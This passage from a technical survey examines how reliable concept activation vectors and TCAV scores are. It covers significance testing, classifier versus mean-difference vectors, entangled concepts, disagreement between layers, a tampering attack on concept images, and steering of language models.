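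The choice of layer can also make intermediate scores impossible. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any layer from which the network computes the class score as a weighted sum, w · a + b, where a is the list of activations. The gradient is then w for every image, so every image has the same sensitivity, w · v, and the TCAV score is exactly 0 or 1 whichever class images are used. This applies near the end of many common image networks, including ResNet-50, where only averaging over positions and a linear layer remain. Rahman and colleagues ran the TCAV tool in Captum, a software library for explaining networks, with its default settings, and 95.8 percent of the scores were exactly 0 or 1.

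### A test against random vectors

Even two groups of randomly chosen images yield a CAV, so a TCAV score must be compared with chance. When both groups are random, the score should average 0.5 over many fits, because swapping the groups reverses the vector and turns a score of, for example, 0.8 into 0.2, and both orders are equally likely.

Kim and colleagues therefore refit each CAV many times, typically 500, with the same concept images and a new batch of random ones. A two-sided t-test then compares the average score with 0.5:

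t = (average score − 0.5) / (s / √n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of refits. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses. They set this number to two, which would lower a threshold of 0.05 to 0.025.

The test removed some misleading results. In one middle layer of GoogLeNet, the concept "dotted" scored high for zebras, but its score varied too much across refits to pass. In the layers that passed, stripes always ranked as the most important of the textures.

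Passing the test with 500 refits is limited evidence that a concept matters, because that many refits can make even a small difference from 0.5 significant. Suppose the scores average 0.54 with a standard deviation of 0.3. With 20 refits, t is 0.6, which is not significant. With 500 refits and the same average score, t is 3.0 and the concept passes. The refits also all use the same concept images, so the test doesn't measure whether a different set of images of striped things would give a similar score.

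Correcting for two hypotheses also does little when researchers test many concepts at many layers. In 150 tests of concepts that have no effect, a threshold of 0.025 would still produce nearly four false positives on average. Glandorf, Fawzi and Käser (2026), in *Scalable and Explainable Learner-Video Interaction Prediction using Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested 15 concepts at 10 places in a network and corrected for all 150 comparisons. With that correction, the usual threshold of 0.05 would require a p-value below about 0.0003 in each test.

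### Comparing one concept with another

Striped images can differ from random photographs in ways unrelated to stripes. For example, they may all be close-ups of fabric. The classifier can use any such difference, and the resulting score can still be consistent across refits.

Relative CAVs address this by replacing the random images with images of related concepts. To get a relative CAV for stripes, Kim and colleagues train a classifier to separate striped images from a pool of dotted and meshed ones. Features that all three textures share no longer help the classifier.

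The choice of comparison images can change the sign of the result. Suppose one neuron responds to close-ups of any texture and another responds only to stripes. Their average activations are (5, 3) for striped images, (5, 0) for dotted ones and (0, 0) for random photographs. If we use the unscaled difference between averages as the CAV, the ordinary CAV (stripes against random photographs) is (5, 3), and the relative CAV (stripes against dots) is (0, 3). Suppose also that zebras seldom appear in close-up, so that the zebra score has the gradient (−1, 1). The sensitivity is then −2 along the ordinary CAV and 3 along the relative one.

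A relative score only compares the chosen concepts with each other. If there are only two, swapping them reverses the vector, so their scores add up to 1 unless some sensitivities are exactly zero. One concept will then look important whenever the other looks unimportant, even if the network hardly uses either.

### Zebras, fire engines and dumbbells

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3, and used relative CAVs in many of the experiments. Red was important for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. These results are reassuring, but a method that only reproduced common sense would also produce them.

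The result for dumbbells is more informative. Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures for each of several concepts and found that "arms" was more important to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts were, even though an arm isn't part of a dumbbell. This agrees with earlier work that used a different method. Researchers had generated images that strongly activate a network's dumbbell output, and the dumbbells in those images had an arm attached.

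Both networks also appeared sensitive to gender and race, although their training labels included neither. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". For ping-pong balls, TCAV supported Stock and Cisse's earlier finding that linked the class to people of one race. The influence of race grew stronger towards the output, while stripes already influenced the zebra score in earlier layers.

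Aslam and colleagues found a similar association in networks trained to tell whether a person in a photograph has blond hair. In their dataset, 99.35 percent of the people with blond hair wear no necktie. With mean-difference CAVs, the score of "necktie" for the class "not blond" was 1.0 at all five layers they tested in each of three image networks. The networks may have learned to use neckties as a shortcut, or the CAV may stand for men in general, and we can't tell which from the score.

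In an appendix, Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on images they had altered to fool a network. The network labelled an image of near-random noise as a zebra with 100 percent confidence, but the TCAV scores for such images were distributed differently from those for real zebras. The researchers suggest that unusual scores could serve as a warning, though they don't consider this a sufficient defence.

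### Diabetic retinopathy

In a medical example, Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can threaten sight, from photographs of the retina. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced form). Doctors look for signs such as microaneurysms and scars from laser treatment, and different signs matter at different grades. For grade 4, the signs that doctors consider relevant had high TCAV scores, and an irrelevant sign had a low score.

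At grade 1, microaneurysms scored high, as expected from the doctors' criteria, but so did a kind of aneurysm labelled HMA, which is more typical of grade 2. The network also often graded mild cases as moderate. Kim and colleagues link this error to the high HMA scores, and the doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to put less emphasis on HMA at grade 1.

By the formula, a high score for HMA at grade 1 means that a step towards HMA raises the output for grade 1. That alone would make the correct answer more likely, but the network mistakenly answered grade 2. The score helps explain this mistake only if the same step raises the output for grade 2 even more. One could test this by taking the derivative of the difference between the two outputs.

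TCAV also did well in an experiment where Kim and colleagues controlled how useful written captions were to a network, so they knew roughly what the network relied on.

### Accuracy and sensitivity

TCAV fits a linear classifier before it computes any sensitivities, and the classifier's accuracy is informative by itself. Kim and colleagues measured this accuracy at each layer on held-out images. It was high throughout the network for simple concepts such as colours, and rose towards the higher layers for more abstract ones such as objects and people. They treat these accuracies as a lower bound on what a layer has learned, because a linear classifier, like Net2Vec, can miss nonlinear encodings.

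Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) explain in *α-TCAV* that the classifier's accuracy tests whether the layer encodes the concept, while the concept sensitivity tests whether the network uses it for the prediction.

In the earlier toy layer, the zebra score is neuron 1 minus neuron 2, which doesn't use the stripes the layer encodes. The concept sensitivity is therefore exactly zero for every image, and the TCAV score is 0. A concept that lowers the zebra score of every image would also get a TCAV score of 0, because the formula counts only positive sensitivities. If the fitted CAV were slightly off, say (0.72, 0.69) instead of (0.71, 0.71), every sensitivity would be 0.03 and the TCAV score would jump to 1, which is one way two runs can disagree.

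A TCAV score is also misleading when the classifier does no better than guessing on new images. The classifier still has a boundary, so its CAV gives sensitivities and a score. Researchers therefore need to check the classifier's accuracy first. For the necktie experiment, Aslam and colleagues report only scores from classifiers that were more than 75 percent accurate.

Glandorf and colleagues report the two measurements separately. They trained a small classifier to predict when students pause or rewind a teaching video. Its inputs were embeddings, lists of numbers that larger pretrained models compute from the images, slide text and speech. GPT-5 labelled 6,000 moments for features such as a visible formula or a change of slide. Each yes-or-no feature was easy to read from at least one type of embedding, where a linear classifier would rank a random moment with the feature above a random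 moment without it at least 82 percent of the time.

Unlike these accuracies, the sensitivities showed whether a concept raised or lowered the prediction. Moving the speech embedding towards "formula" tended to raise the prediction that students would pause, while moving the slide-text embedding towards it tended to lower the prediction. However, the researchers computed the embeddings in advance, so the derivatives pass only through the small classifier. They are evidence about what that classifier uses, but not about how the large models that produced the embeddings work.

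Rahman and colleagues tested whether TCAV can identify a concept that a network is known to need. They trained 16 networks to detect one skin feature each, such as unusual pigmentation. Another model had labelled the features, and they matched the training images so that those with and without the feature differed mainly in that feature. TCAV passed if the feature had the highest average score, and its scores differed significantly from those of random CAVs, in at least six of eight settings. It passed for 11 of the 16 networks and failed for all four vision transformers and one ResNet-50.

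A much simpler method found the right feature in all 16. It fits a regression that predicts each network's output from estimates of the skin features and the image's colour. But the matching made this task easy by removing most of the correlation between features that would normally mislead a regression. Rahman and colleagues attribute part of TCAV's weaker result to the last layers, where the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. They didn't test every version of TCAV.

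### Small steps and large ones

Concept sensitivity, like a pixel gradient, measures only the effect of a very small change. Suppose a network's zebra score equals the amount of stripes up to 3 and then stays at 3. For a photograph with a stripe value of 4, a small change in stripes has no effect, so the sensitivity is zero and the photograph doesn't count towards the TCAV score. Removing the stripes altogether, however, would lower the zebra score from 3 to 0. Typical zebra photographs may well have more stripes than the network needs to reach its highest zebra score, and the TCAV score would then underestimate how much the network relies on stripes.

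A positive derivative can also be misleading, because the score may fall if the concept increases by a larger amount. For example, if the zebra score is 4s − s², where s is the amount of stripes, the score is 3 and rising at s = 1, but −5 at s = 5.

Rahman and colleagues compared TCAV with a method that makes large changes. They trained an image generator with an adjustable setting for each skin feature, moved one setting from 0 to 1 while holding the others constant, and measured how the classifier's output changed. The method identified the right feature in all 16 networks with known targets. In all 15 melanoma classifiers trained on one dataset, more pigmentation raised the melanoma output, by 3.12 on average.

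Large changes also have a drawback, since they rarely affect only one feature. A separate model estimated that turning up pigmentation increased a different feature, a blue-whitish veil over the lesion, by 7.2 standard deviations and pigmentation itself by only 3.2. A later analysis suggested that the veil accounted for at most 18 percent of the pigmentation effect, but most of the variation in the classifiers' responses remained unexplained.

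### The models of 2025 and 2026

TCAV needs only a layer of activations, a set of examples and an output with a derivative, so researchers have used it on much more than photographs. Wenkmann and Garreau ran it on four image classifiers, including a vision transformer, and on a small network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They also ran it on two language models, BERT and SmolLM2-1.7B, and on CLIP and LLaVA-1.5, which combine images and text. BERT classified film reviews, and the concepts were lists of positive, negative and neutral adjectives. CLIP has no class scores, so they replaced the zebra score with the similarity between a picture and the words "a photo of a zebra". As of late 2026, most of these models are several years old or small by current standards.

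Transformers require an additional choice, because they keep a separate list of activations for each piece of text or patch of an image. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) computes a derivative for each piece or patch and also uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much each one draws on the others. The paper applies this method to BERT and a vision transformer.

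Many other applications are medical. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent and Robust Artificial Intelligence-Driven Electrocardiogram Model for Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, tested a network that detects a weakly pumping heart from electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They chose nine concepts that doctors regard as signs of risk. Left bundle branch block, a fault in how the electrical signal spreads, scored 0.984 in the first of the network's four blocks. Lee and colleagues take the high scores as evidence that the network is consistent with medical knowledge. A random concept had little importance in the first and last blocks, which supports their interpretation. A better check would have included a real heart abnormality unrelated to weak pumping, because high scores for nine expected signs don't show that an unrelated one would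 score low.

Researchers studying tissue samples can use TCAV to test whether a network relies on immune cells within a tumour to predict the tumour's grade. But *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review, finds that the method "remains largely research-focused".

In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) asked doctors what they thought of TCAV. Their network, a ResNet152, sorts images from inside the digestive tract into normal and abnormal. The concept "polyp" scored 1 for abnormal images and 0 for normal ones with each of 20 pairs of example sets, while "instrument" was not significant. The researchers consider this medically sensible, because all the abnormal images contained polyps and instruments appeared in both groups.

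The perfect scores may be partly due to the choice of layer. One of the largest entries in the CAVs was for filter 1,063, and only the last stage of a ResNet152 has layers with that many filters. If the activations came from the end of that stage, Aslam and colleagues' proof applies, and the scores had to be 0 or 1. Of the five gastroenterologists who saw the scores, three had a positive impression and two a negative one. One of the five thought the scores contained too little information, and another thought they were useful for checking whether the network uses the right patterns.

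## Does a concept vector stand for the concept it is named after?

A high TCAV score for "polyp" is evidence about polyps only if the CAV points in the direction the layer's activations move when a polyp appears. The usual classifier CAV may point elsewhere, because the direction that best separates two groups of images can differ from the direction of the concept.

### A neuron the concept doesn't affect

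Suppose a layer has two neurons. When an image contains the concept, neuron 1 outputs 2 more on average and neuron 2's average doesn't change, so the concept's direction is (1, 0). Both neurons also vary for other reasons, such as lighting. This noise follows a bell curve, with a variance of 1 in each neuron and a correlation of 0.8 between the two.

Neuron 2 is useful to a classifier even though the concept has no effect on it. The noise in the two neurons mostly rises and falls together, so neuron 2 gives an estimate of the noise in neuron 1, which the classifier can subtract. If d is the concept's average shift and Σ contains the covariances of the noise, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to

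w = Σ⁻¹ d

In this example, that gives the direction (1, −0.8), 39 degrees from the concept's direction. The subtraction lowers the noise variance from 1 to 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36. If half the images contain the concept, accuracy rises from 84 percent with neuron 1 alone to 95 percent.

Suppose the class score is minus the output of neuron 2. Adding the concept to an image changes only neuron 1, so the score stays the same. But the gradient is (0, −1) for every image, and its dot product with the CAV, (1, −0.8), is 0.8. The concept sensitivity is therefore positive for every image, and the TCAV score is 1. Refitting the CAV many times wouldn't expose the error, because with enough images each refit would give nearly the same vector.

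The angle can be much larger than 39 degrees. If the noise in neuron 1 has five times the standard deviation of the noise in neuron 2, the best classifier points along (1, −4), which is 76 degrees off.

This problem was known when TCAV appeared. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), including Been Kim of TCAV, give a similar example in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*. The signal runs along (1, 0), an unrelated "distractor" runs along (1, 1), and the best weights are (1, −1), which cancel the distractor completely. If the distractor changes direction, the weights have to change direction too. They credit the argument to earlier work on brain imaging by Haufe and colleagues, and apply it to heatmaps, since the gradient of a linear model is its weight vector. It also applies to the weights of the classifier behind a CAV.

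### The difference between two averages

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose replacing the classifier with the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. They call this difference a pattern-CAV. In the example it is (2, 0) however the noise is correlated, because the noise averages out.

The sensitivity along this vector is zero, and so is the TCAV score. Pahde and colleagues instead treat a score of 0.5 as the sign that a concept has no influence. The two values are consistent because, with a limited number of images, small errors in the vector would give about half the refits a score of 1 and the other half a score of 0, which averages to about 0.5.

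The mean difference is also more robust to a change of scale. Suppose the concept raises both neurons by 1 and their noise is equal and uncorrelated, so that the classifier and the mean difference both point along (1, 1). The class score is neuron 1 minus twice neuron 2, which gives a sensitivity of −1 and a TCAV score of 0. Now divide the output of neuron 1 by ten and have the next layer multiply it by ten. The network computes the same class scores, but its gradient is now (10, −2). The mean difference becomes (0.1, 1), and its sensitivity is still −1. Pahde and colleagues prove that the weights of a logistic regression without a penalty scale inversely with the activations, so the classifier CAV becomes (10, 1). Its sensitivity is 98, and the TCAV score rises from 0 to 1. Rescaling all neurons to the same range before fitting the classifier reduces this problem, but Pahde and colleagues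 say that researchers often skip that step.

To test the vectors on real networks, they needed concepts whose true direction they could measure. They added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of children's hands, and generated cartoon birds in which one body part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, determines the class. For each image they had one version with the concept and one without, and took the difference between the two versions' activation vectors as the true direction for that image.

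The mean-difference CAV had a significantly higher average cosine with the true directions than the classifier CAV in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and for all three datasets. The classifier CAV was better at separating images with the concept from images without it. The cosine comparison favors the mean-difference CAV, because the true directions are themselves differences, and the average of many differences is a difference between two averages. But it is a reasonable standard for TCAV, which is supposed to show what would happen if an image had more of the concept.

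The bird networks could also be used to check the TCAV scores, because they had to use the body part that defined the class, while every other part varied at random. Pahde and colleagues measured how far each score was from 0.5. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the mean-difference CAVs reached the maximum distance of 0.5, but the classifier CAVs did not. In ResNet18, all the CAVs reached it, perhaps only because the layer was one of those near the output where every TCAV score is 0 or 1. The measure also ignores whether a score is above or below 0.5, so a score of 0 for a part that the class requires would count as perfect.

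### Removing a shortcut

A more practical test is whether a CAV can help remove a shortcut, a feature that predicts the class in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. Pahde and colleagues put timestamps on 1 percent of the melanoma images and raised the brightness of 20 percent of the X-rays in one age group. They then trained each network further with a penalty on the square of the concept sensitivity, to make the class score respond less to movement along the CAV. They added the shortcut to every test image, so a network that still relied on it would make many errors. The table gives the accuracy on these images.

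| Network and shortcut | No correction | Best of four classifier CAVs | Mean-difference CAV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16, brightness | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| VGG16, timestamp | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| ResNet18, brightness | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| ResNet18, timestamp | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

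The mean-difference CAV did best in five of the six cases, even against the best classifier CAV picked after the results were known. But using it sometimes did harm. In ResNet18, removing the timestamp with it lowered accuracy on images without timestamps from 0.84 to 0.76, while the classifier CAVs left accuracy at 0.82 or higher.

The advantage largely disappeared for a real shortcut, the band-aids in some of the skin photographs. With band-aids pasted onto the test images, ResNet18's accuracy was 0.79 whichever method was used, and also when none was. EfficientNet-B0's accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.79 with the mean-difference CAV. Pahde and colleagues point out that these two networks hardly depended on band-aids to begin with, and that the automatic pasting made mistakes.

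They still consider classifier CAVs better for deciding whether an image contains a concept. Reading a concept and changing it call for different vectors, as Emneby and colleagues also found for birth years in Llama-2-7B.

### Neckties and men

Averaging removes noise unrelated to the concept, but it keeps everything that differs on average between the two groups of images. Suppose a necktie raises neuron 1 by 1 and a man's face raises neuron 2 by 2. If men appear in 90 percent of the photographs with neckties and 40 percent of those without, the mean difference is 1 for neuron 1 and 2 × 0.5 = 1 for neuron 2. The mean-difference CAV for "necktie" is then (1, 1), halfway between the directions for neckties and men. If there is little noise, a classifier can separate the photographs perfectly with neuron 1 alone, so the classifier CAV is right and the mean-difference CAV is 45 degrees off.

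This doubt applies to the high necktie scores for "not blond" that Aslam and colleagues found with mean-difference CAVs. Pahde and colleagues assume in their argument that the distractors are independent of the concept, and leave correlated concepts to future work.

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) call a CAV entangled with a second concept if images with the second concept always lie farther along the CAV than images without it. Real activations seldom meet this strict condition, so in practice they measure the cosines between CAVs. To study entanglement, they built a dataset of artificial images called Elements. Each image contains several shapes, and the researchers choose the colour, texture, size and position of each shape and which properties define each class.

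Networks were trained on three versions of the Elements dataset. In the first, colours and shapes were independent, and the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive association. In the second, only triangles could be red, and the two CAVs became slightly similar. In the third, red and triangles always occurred together, and the two CAVs were almost as similar as CAVs fitted repeatedly for the same concept. CAVs for concepts that exclude each other often had negative cosines, so the vector for "red" also meant "not blue" and "not green".

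The class "striped triangles" depends only on stripes and triangles. In the first version, only those two concepts had high TCAV scores across several layers. In the second, "red" also scored high. Nicolson and colleagues consider this score misleading. They argue that the network is unlikely to use red, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle. This shows that red isn't necessary for the network to recognise the class, but the network could still use red as extra evidence for a triangle and classify every image correctly. Red would be useful evidence, since every red shape in the training data was a triangle. Recolouring a shape and measuring the change in the class score would show whether the network uses red.

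### Forcing correlated concepts apart

If correlated concepts produce similar CAVs, one remedy is to fit all the CAVs together and penalise similarity. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, start from mean-difference CAVs and minimise

loss = L_CAV + α · ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

L_CAV measures how well the vectors fit their concepts. C has one CAV per row, so CCᵀ contains the cosine between each pair of CAVs, and I is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The second term is a penalty that is zero when all the CAVs are perpendicular, and the constant α sets its strength.

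On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes, the CAVs became almost perpendicular to one another within 300 rounds of training. On average they separated the images nearly as well as before, though the vector for "pale skin" improved and the one for "young" got worse. When α was very large, their accuracy fell sharply.

Erogullari and colleagues then used the vectors to edit photographs. They changed a photograph's activation vector and used an image generator to turn the result back into a picture. Moving the activation vector along the original CAV for "necktie" added neckties, but also moustaches and glasses. In the examples they show, the perpendicular CAV added the necktie and changed the face much less.

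They also tested removing the timestamp's influence from the network. They stamped a time on 40 percent of the training photographs of blond people and 0.5 percent of the others, then added a white box to half of the stamped photographs and a tenth of the unstamped ones. Subtracting activity along the original timestamp CAV made the network slightly more accurate on stamped test images and much less accurate on clean ones. Subtracting along the perpendicular CAV worked well on both. The researchers knew that the stamps and boxes were separate, so a method that separates them should do better in this test.

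It is less clear that vectors for real concepts should be perpendicular. The network may represent beards and moustaches with some of the same activity because they look alike, in which case their vectors shouldn't be perpendicular. The penalty also doesn't determine which vector should move. In the necktie example, the faulty vector for neckties lies at 45 degrees and the correct vector for men at 90 degrees. Moving only the necktie vector, to 0 degrees, corrects the error. If both vectors move equally, they end up at 22.5 and 112.5 degrees, and both are wrong.

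### The same concept in another layer

A concept's TCAV scores can disagree from layer to layer. Nicolson and colleagues call two CAVs consistent if moving along one in an earlier layer has exactly the same effect as moving along the other in a later layer:

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂ for every input

Here a is the earlier layer's activation vector, f computes the later layer's activations from a, and v₁ and v₂ are the two CAVs. The paper proves that this is possible only if f is the sum of a linear function, a constant and a function that repeats with every step of v₁.

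A single ReLU shows why that is unlikely. Let f(a) be a − 2 when a is above 2, and zero otherwise. Adding 1 to an activation of 3 raises the output by 1, but adding 1 to an activation of 0 leaves the output at 0, so no single v₂ can match both changes.

Almost no trained network could meet this condition, so the size of the mismatch is more informative than whether there is one. Nicolson and colleagues found that, for stripes in a ResNet-50, CAVs from two layers matched each other better than random vectors did, but less well than a vector optimised to match, and even that vector left some error. They suspect that CAVs from different layers represent different components of a concept.

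These differences can reverse a TCAV score. In a network trained on Elements, the concept "cross" appeared to raise the score for "solid red squares" in one layer and lower it in the next, although a classifier could identify shapes from every layer with at least 93 percent accuracy. In the ResNet-50, stripes positively influenced "tiger" and "leopard" in the penultimate layer tested, while the earlier layers showed no sensitivity. Someone who tested only one layer could have reached either conclusion, depending on which layer they chose.

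To measure how common this is, Nicolson and colleagues compute |2p − 1|, where p is the share of layers whose TCAV score is above the chance level. The result is 1 if all layers fall on the same side of that level and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 for 16 concepts and six classes on ImageNet, so on average about 8 percent of layers on Elements and 7 percent on ImageNet fell on the minority side. Even splits were rare, at 5.5 percent of cases on Elements and 2.1 percent on ImageNet. But in 23 percent of cases on Elements and 14 percent on ImageNet, the result was 0.5 or lower, meaning at least a quarter of the layers fell on the opposite side from the rest.

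### Stripes on the left

A convolutional CAV can also encode where a concept appears, because it has separate weights for each position. Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV spatially dependent if images with the concept in one place always lie farther along it than images with the concept elsewhere. Net2Vec's vectors can't depend on position in this way because they have only one weight per filter.

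To find whether a CAV depends on position, they map the length of its weights at each position. When the example images had stripes only on the left, the weights for the right side were close to zero, so the right side contributed almost nothing to the TCAV score. When the stripes were at random places, the map was even, at least when averaged over many fits.

Nicolson and colleagues compare CAVs for the same concept in different locations to test whether a network treats the concept the same way wherever it appears. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the CAV for stripes on the left had a high TCAV score, while the score for stripes on the right often didn't differ significantly from chance. An ordinary probe dataset can make a CAV depend on location by accident, for example if people usually photograph the concept in the centre.

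### Rulers and blood vessels in skin images

Nicolson and colleagues applied these checks to a ResNet50 that detects melanoma. The network had an area under the curve of 0.91, meaning it had a 91% chance of ranking a random melanoma above a random harmless lesion. They tested 12 medical concepts that experts had labelled, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, and three possible shortcuts (dark corners, dark borders and rulers).

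When the researchers used random skin images as the comparison, the classifiers behind the CAVs for the medical concepts were right only 50 to 65 percent of the time, and guessing would be right half the time. The vectors therefore encoded little about the concepts. Their TCAV scores still looked convincing, because they agreed across layers and were high for the irregular features that doctors associate with melanoma.

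Using images without the feature as the comparison raised the accuracy to between 60 and 75 percent, but concepts with opposite meanings often had the most similar vectors. For example, the vector for regular blood vessels had a cosine of 0.11 with the one for irregular blood vessels, and zero or negative cosines with all the others. Both vectors had the same comparison images, in which no such vessels were visible, so both probably point partly towards "vessels present". A relative CAV, fitted to separate regular from irregular vessels directly, would be a better test of the difference. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set of medical CAVs can give meaningful TCAV scores.

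The CAVs for the shortcuts were more accurate, at 80 to 90 percent. The map for dark borders had most of its weight at the top of the image, and randomly flipping the example images improved the CAV's accuracy. "Ruler" still had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in another. The accuracies of those two CAVs differed by less than one percentage point, so the researchers drew no conclusion about rulers.

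They think people can keep using CAVs, but recommend testing several layers, checking that the cosines between related concepts make sense, and mapping the weights by position. The melanoma case supports these checks, because without them a consistent and medically sensible set of scores would have seemed like strong evidence.

### Which photographs define the concept

A CAV depends on the photographs used to fit it, much as a Net2Vec vector depends on the task. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) fitted two CAVs for each of 32 concepts in one scene-recognition network, one on each of two parts of BRODEN. The cosine between a concept's two vectors averaged about 0.08, so they were almost perpendicular.

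| Concept | Area under the curve, ADE20k | Area under the curve, Pascal | Cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ceiling | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Box | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| Pole | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| Bag | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| Rock | 0.93 | 0.83 | −0.02 |

Each vector detected its concept well within its own dataset, so checking the classifier's accuracy there wouldn't have revealed the disagreement. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the datasets caused it. For instance, dogs appear in 12 percent of Pascal images and 0.5 percent of ADE20k images.

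A low cosine between the two CAVs doesn't prove that the network represents rocks differently in the two datasets. In the example with two neurons, if the noise correlation is 0.8 in one dataset and −0.8 in the other, the classifier CAVs are (1, −0.8) and (1, 0.8). Their cosine is only 0.22, although the concept shifts the same neuron by the same amount in both datasets. The classifier trained on the first dataset would be right 95 percent of the time on that dataset but 72 percent of the time on the second. Also comparing mean-difference CAVs would help show how much of the disagreement comes from the noise.

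The label given to a single neuron also depends on the probe dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues used Network Dissection to label 123 neurons, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal, and 60 of them received very different labels. One neuron was labelled a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. The researchers recommend using a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data.

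They also found that many concepts are harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors, all of which were harder for a linear classifier to recognise than bathrooms. It would be odd if the network had to recognise a screen door to recognise a bathroom. The classifier used features from a different network, though, so this is indirect evidence about the scene network.

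### Tampering with the example images

Someone can also change a CAV on purpose. Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, altered the concept images but not the network or the class images. They adjusted the pixels so that the images' activations moved towards the average activation of unrelated pictures, or of pictures of another concept. No pixel value changed by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

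After the change, stripes no longer seemed important to the class "zebra", and scales seemed much less important to several snake classes. Altering photographs of corgis so that their activations resembled those of honeycomb patterns made the concept "corgi" seem important to the class "honeycomb". The strength of the effect varied with the concept, class and layer. Images that Brown and Kvinge altered using one network also misled TCAV on others, including a vision transformer, so an attacker doesn't need access to the network under study.

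Mean-difference CAVs would be a poor defence, since the attack moves the average activation directly. The attacker needs access to the concept images, which is a realistic risk for anyone who collects them from the internet. However, these experiments don't show that ordinary photographs produce such errors by chance.

### Concepts without a single direction

All these CAVs assume that one direction can represent the concept. This assumption fails if a layer encodes a concept by having exactly one of two neurons active. The activations with the concept are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and those without it are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both groups average (0.5, 0.5), so the mean difference is zero, and no straight line separates them. Raising neuron 1 from 0 to 1 adds the concept if neuron 2 is inactive and removes it if neuron 2 is active.

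One reply is to represent a concept by a region of the activation space. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) describes concept activation regions, a 2022 method of this kind, as a way to drop the assumption that a straight boundary separates the concept from everything else. A region can have any shape, so it would handle the example. But as Schwalbe and colleagues argued in defence of weighted sums, a more flexible boundary makes it harder to tell whether the layer or the fitting procedure extracted the concept.

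Walker keeps a single vector but fits it to the shape of the boundary between two concepts. The method finds pairs of images on opposite sides of this boundary, takes the direction between the images in each pair, and then finds the vector most similar to all these directions. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, moving along this vector almost always raised the target digit's score faster than moving along a classifier CAV.

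Walker takes this as a sign that the new vector better represents the relation between the digits. The result is weak evidence for that, because the gradient of a score is the direction that raises it fastest, and following it can raise the score without making a 7 look any more like a 0. The vectors from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 should also add up to roughly the vector from 1 to 3, and Walker's did so much more often than classifier CAVs. This is better evidence, because the vectors weren't fitted to do this.

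### Adding a concept to a language model

The most direct test of a concept vector is to add it to the activations and see what changes. In language models this is called steering, and the effect shows in the text the model writes. Steering moves the activations a large step along the vector, whereas TCAV's derivative measures the effect of a tiny step.

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 ways of making a model express a concept, including mean-difference vectors. For each concept, they used 72 pairs of answers to the same instructions, with one answer in each pair expressing the concept. Another language model rated the steered answers from 0 to 2 for how clearly they expressed the concept, how well they addressed the instruction and how fluent they were. *AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark, rates concepts on the same scale, where 1 means the concept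 is present but minimal or awkward.

The results below are for Gemma-2-2B, a small model by 2026 standards. They compare mean-difference vectors with prompting the model, using a short text that another language model wrote for each concept. The other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean difference, English | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
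| Mean difference, other languages | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Prompt, English | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Prompt, other languages | 1.03 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The mean-difference vectors carry something of the concept, since they made it more present in answers both in English and in other languages. But at the strength that gave the best combined rating, the English answers lost nearly as much in relevance and fluency as they gained in the concept, and the answers in other languages lost about twice as much as they gained.

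The weights of a linear classifier did even worse. Yang and colleagues break down results by language only for methods that raised the combined rating by at least 0.1, and the classifier weights aren't among them. This fits Pahde and colleagues' argument that classifier weights are better for detecting a concept than for adding it.

Side effects alone don't show that a vector stands for the wrong thing, because any large push can move activations to values the later layers never received in training. But Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved the model on tests unrelated to the concept, and that reversing the vector removed or reversed the improvement. A general disturbance should do the same in both directions, so they attribute the effect to other concepts mixed into the vectors.

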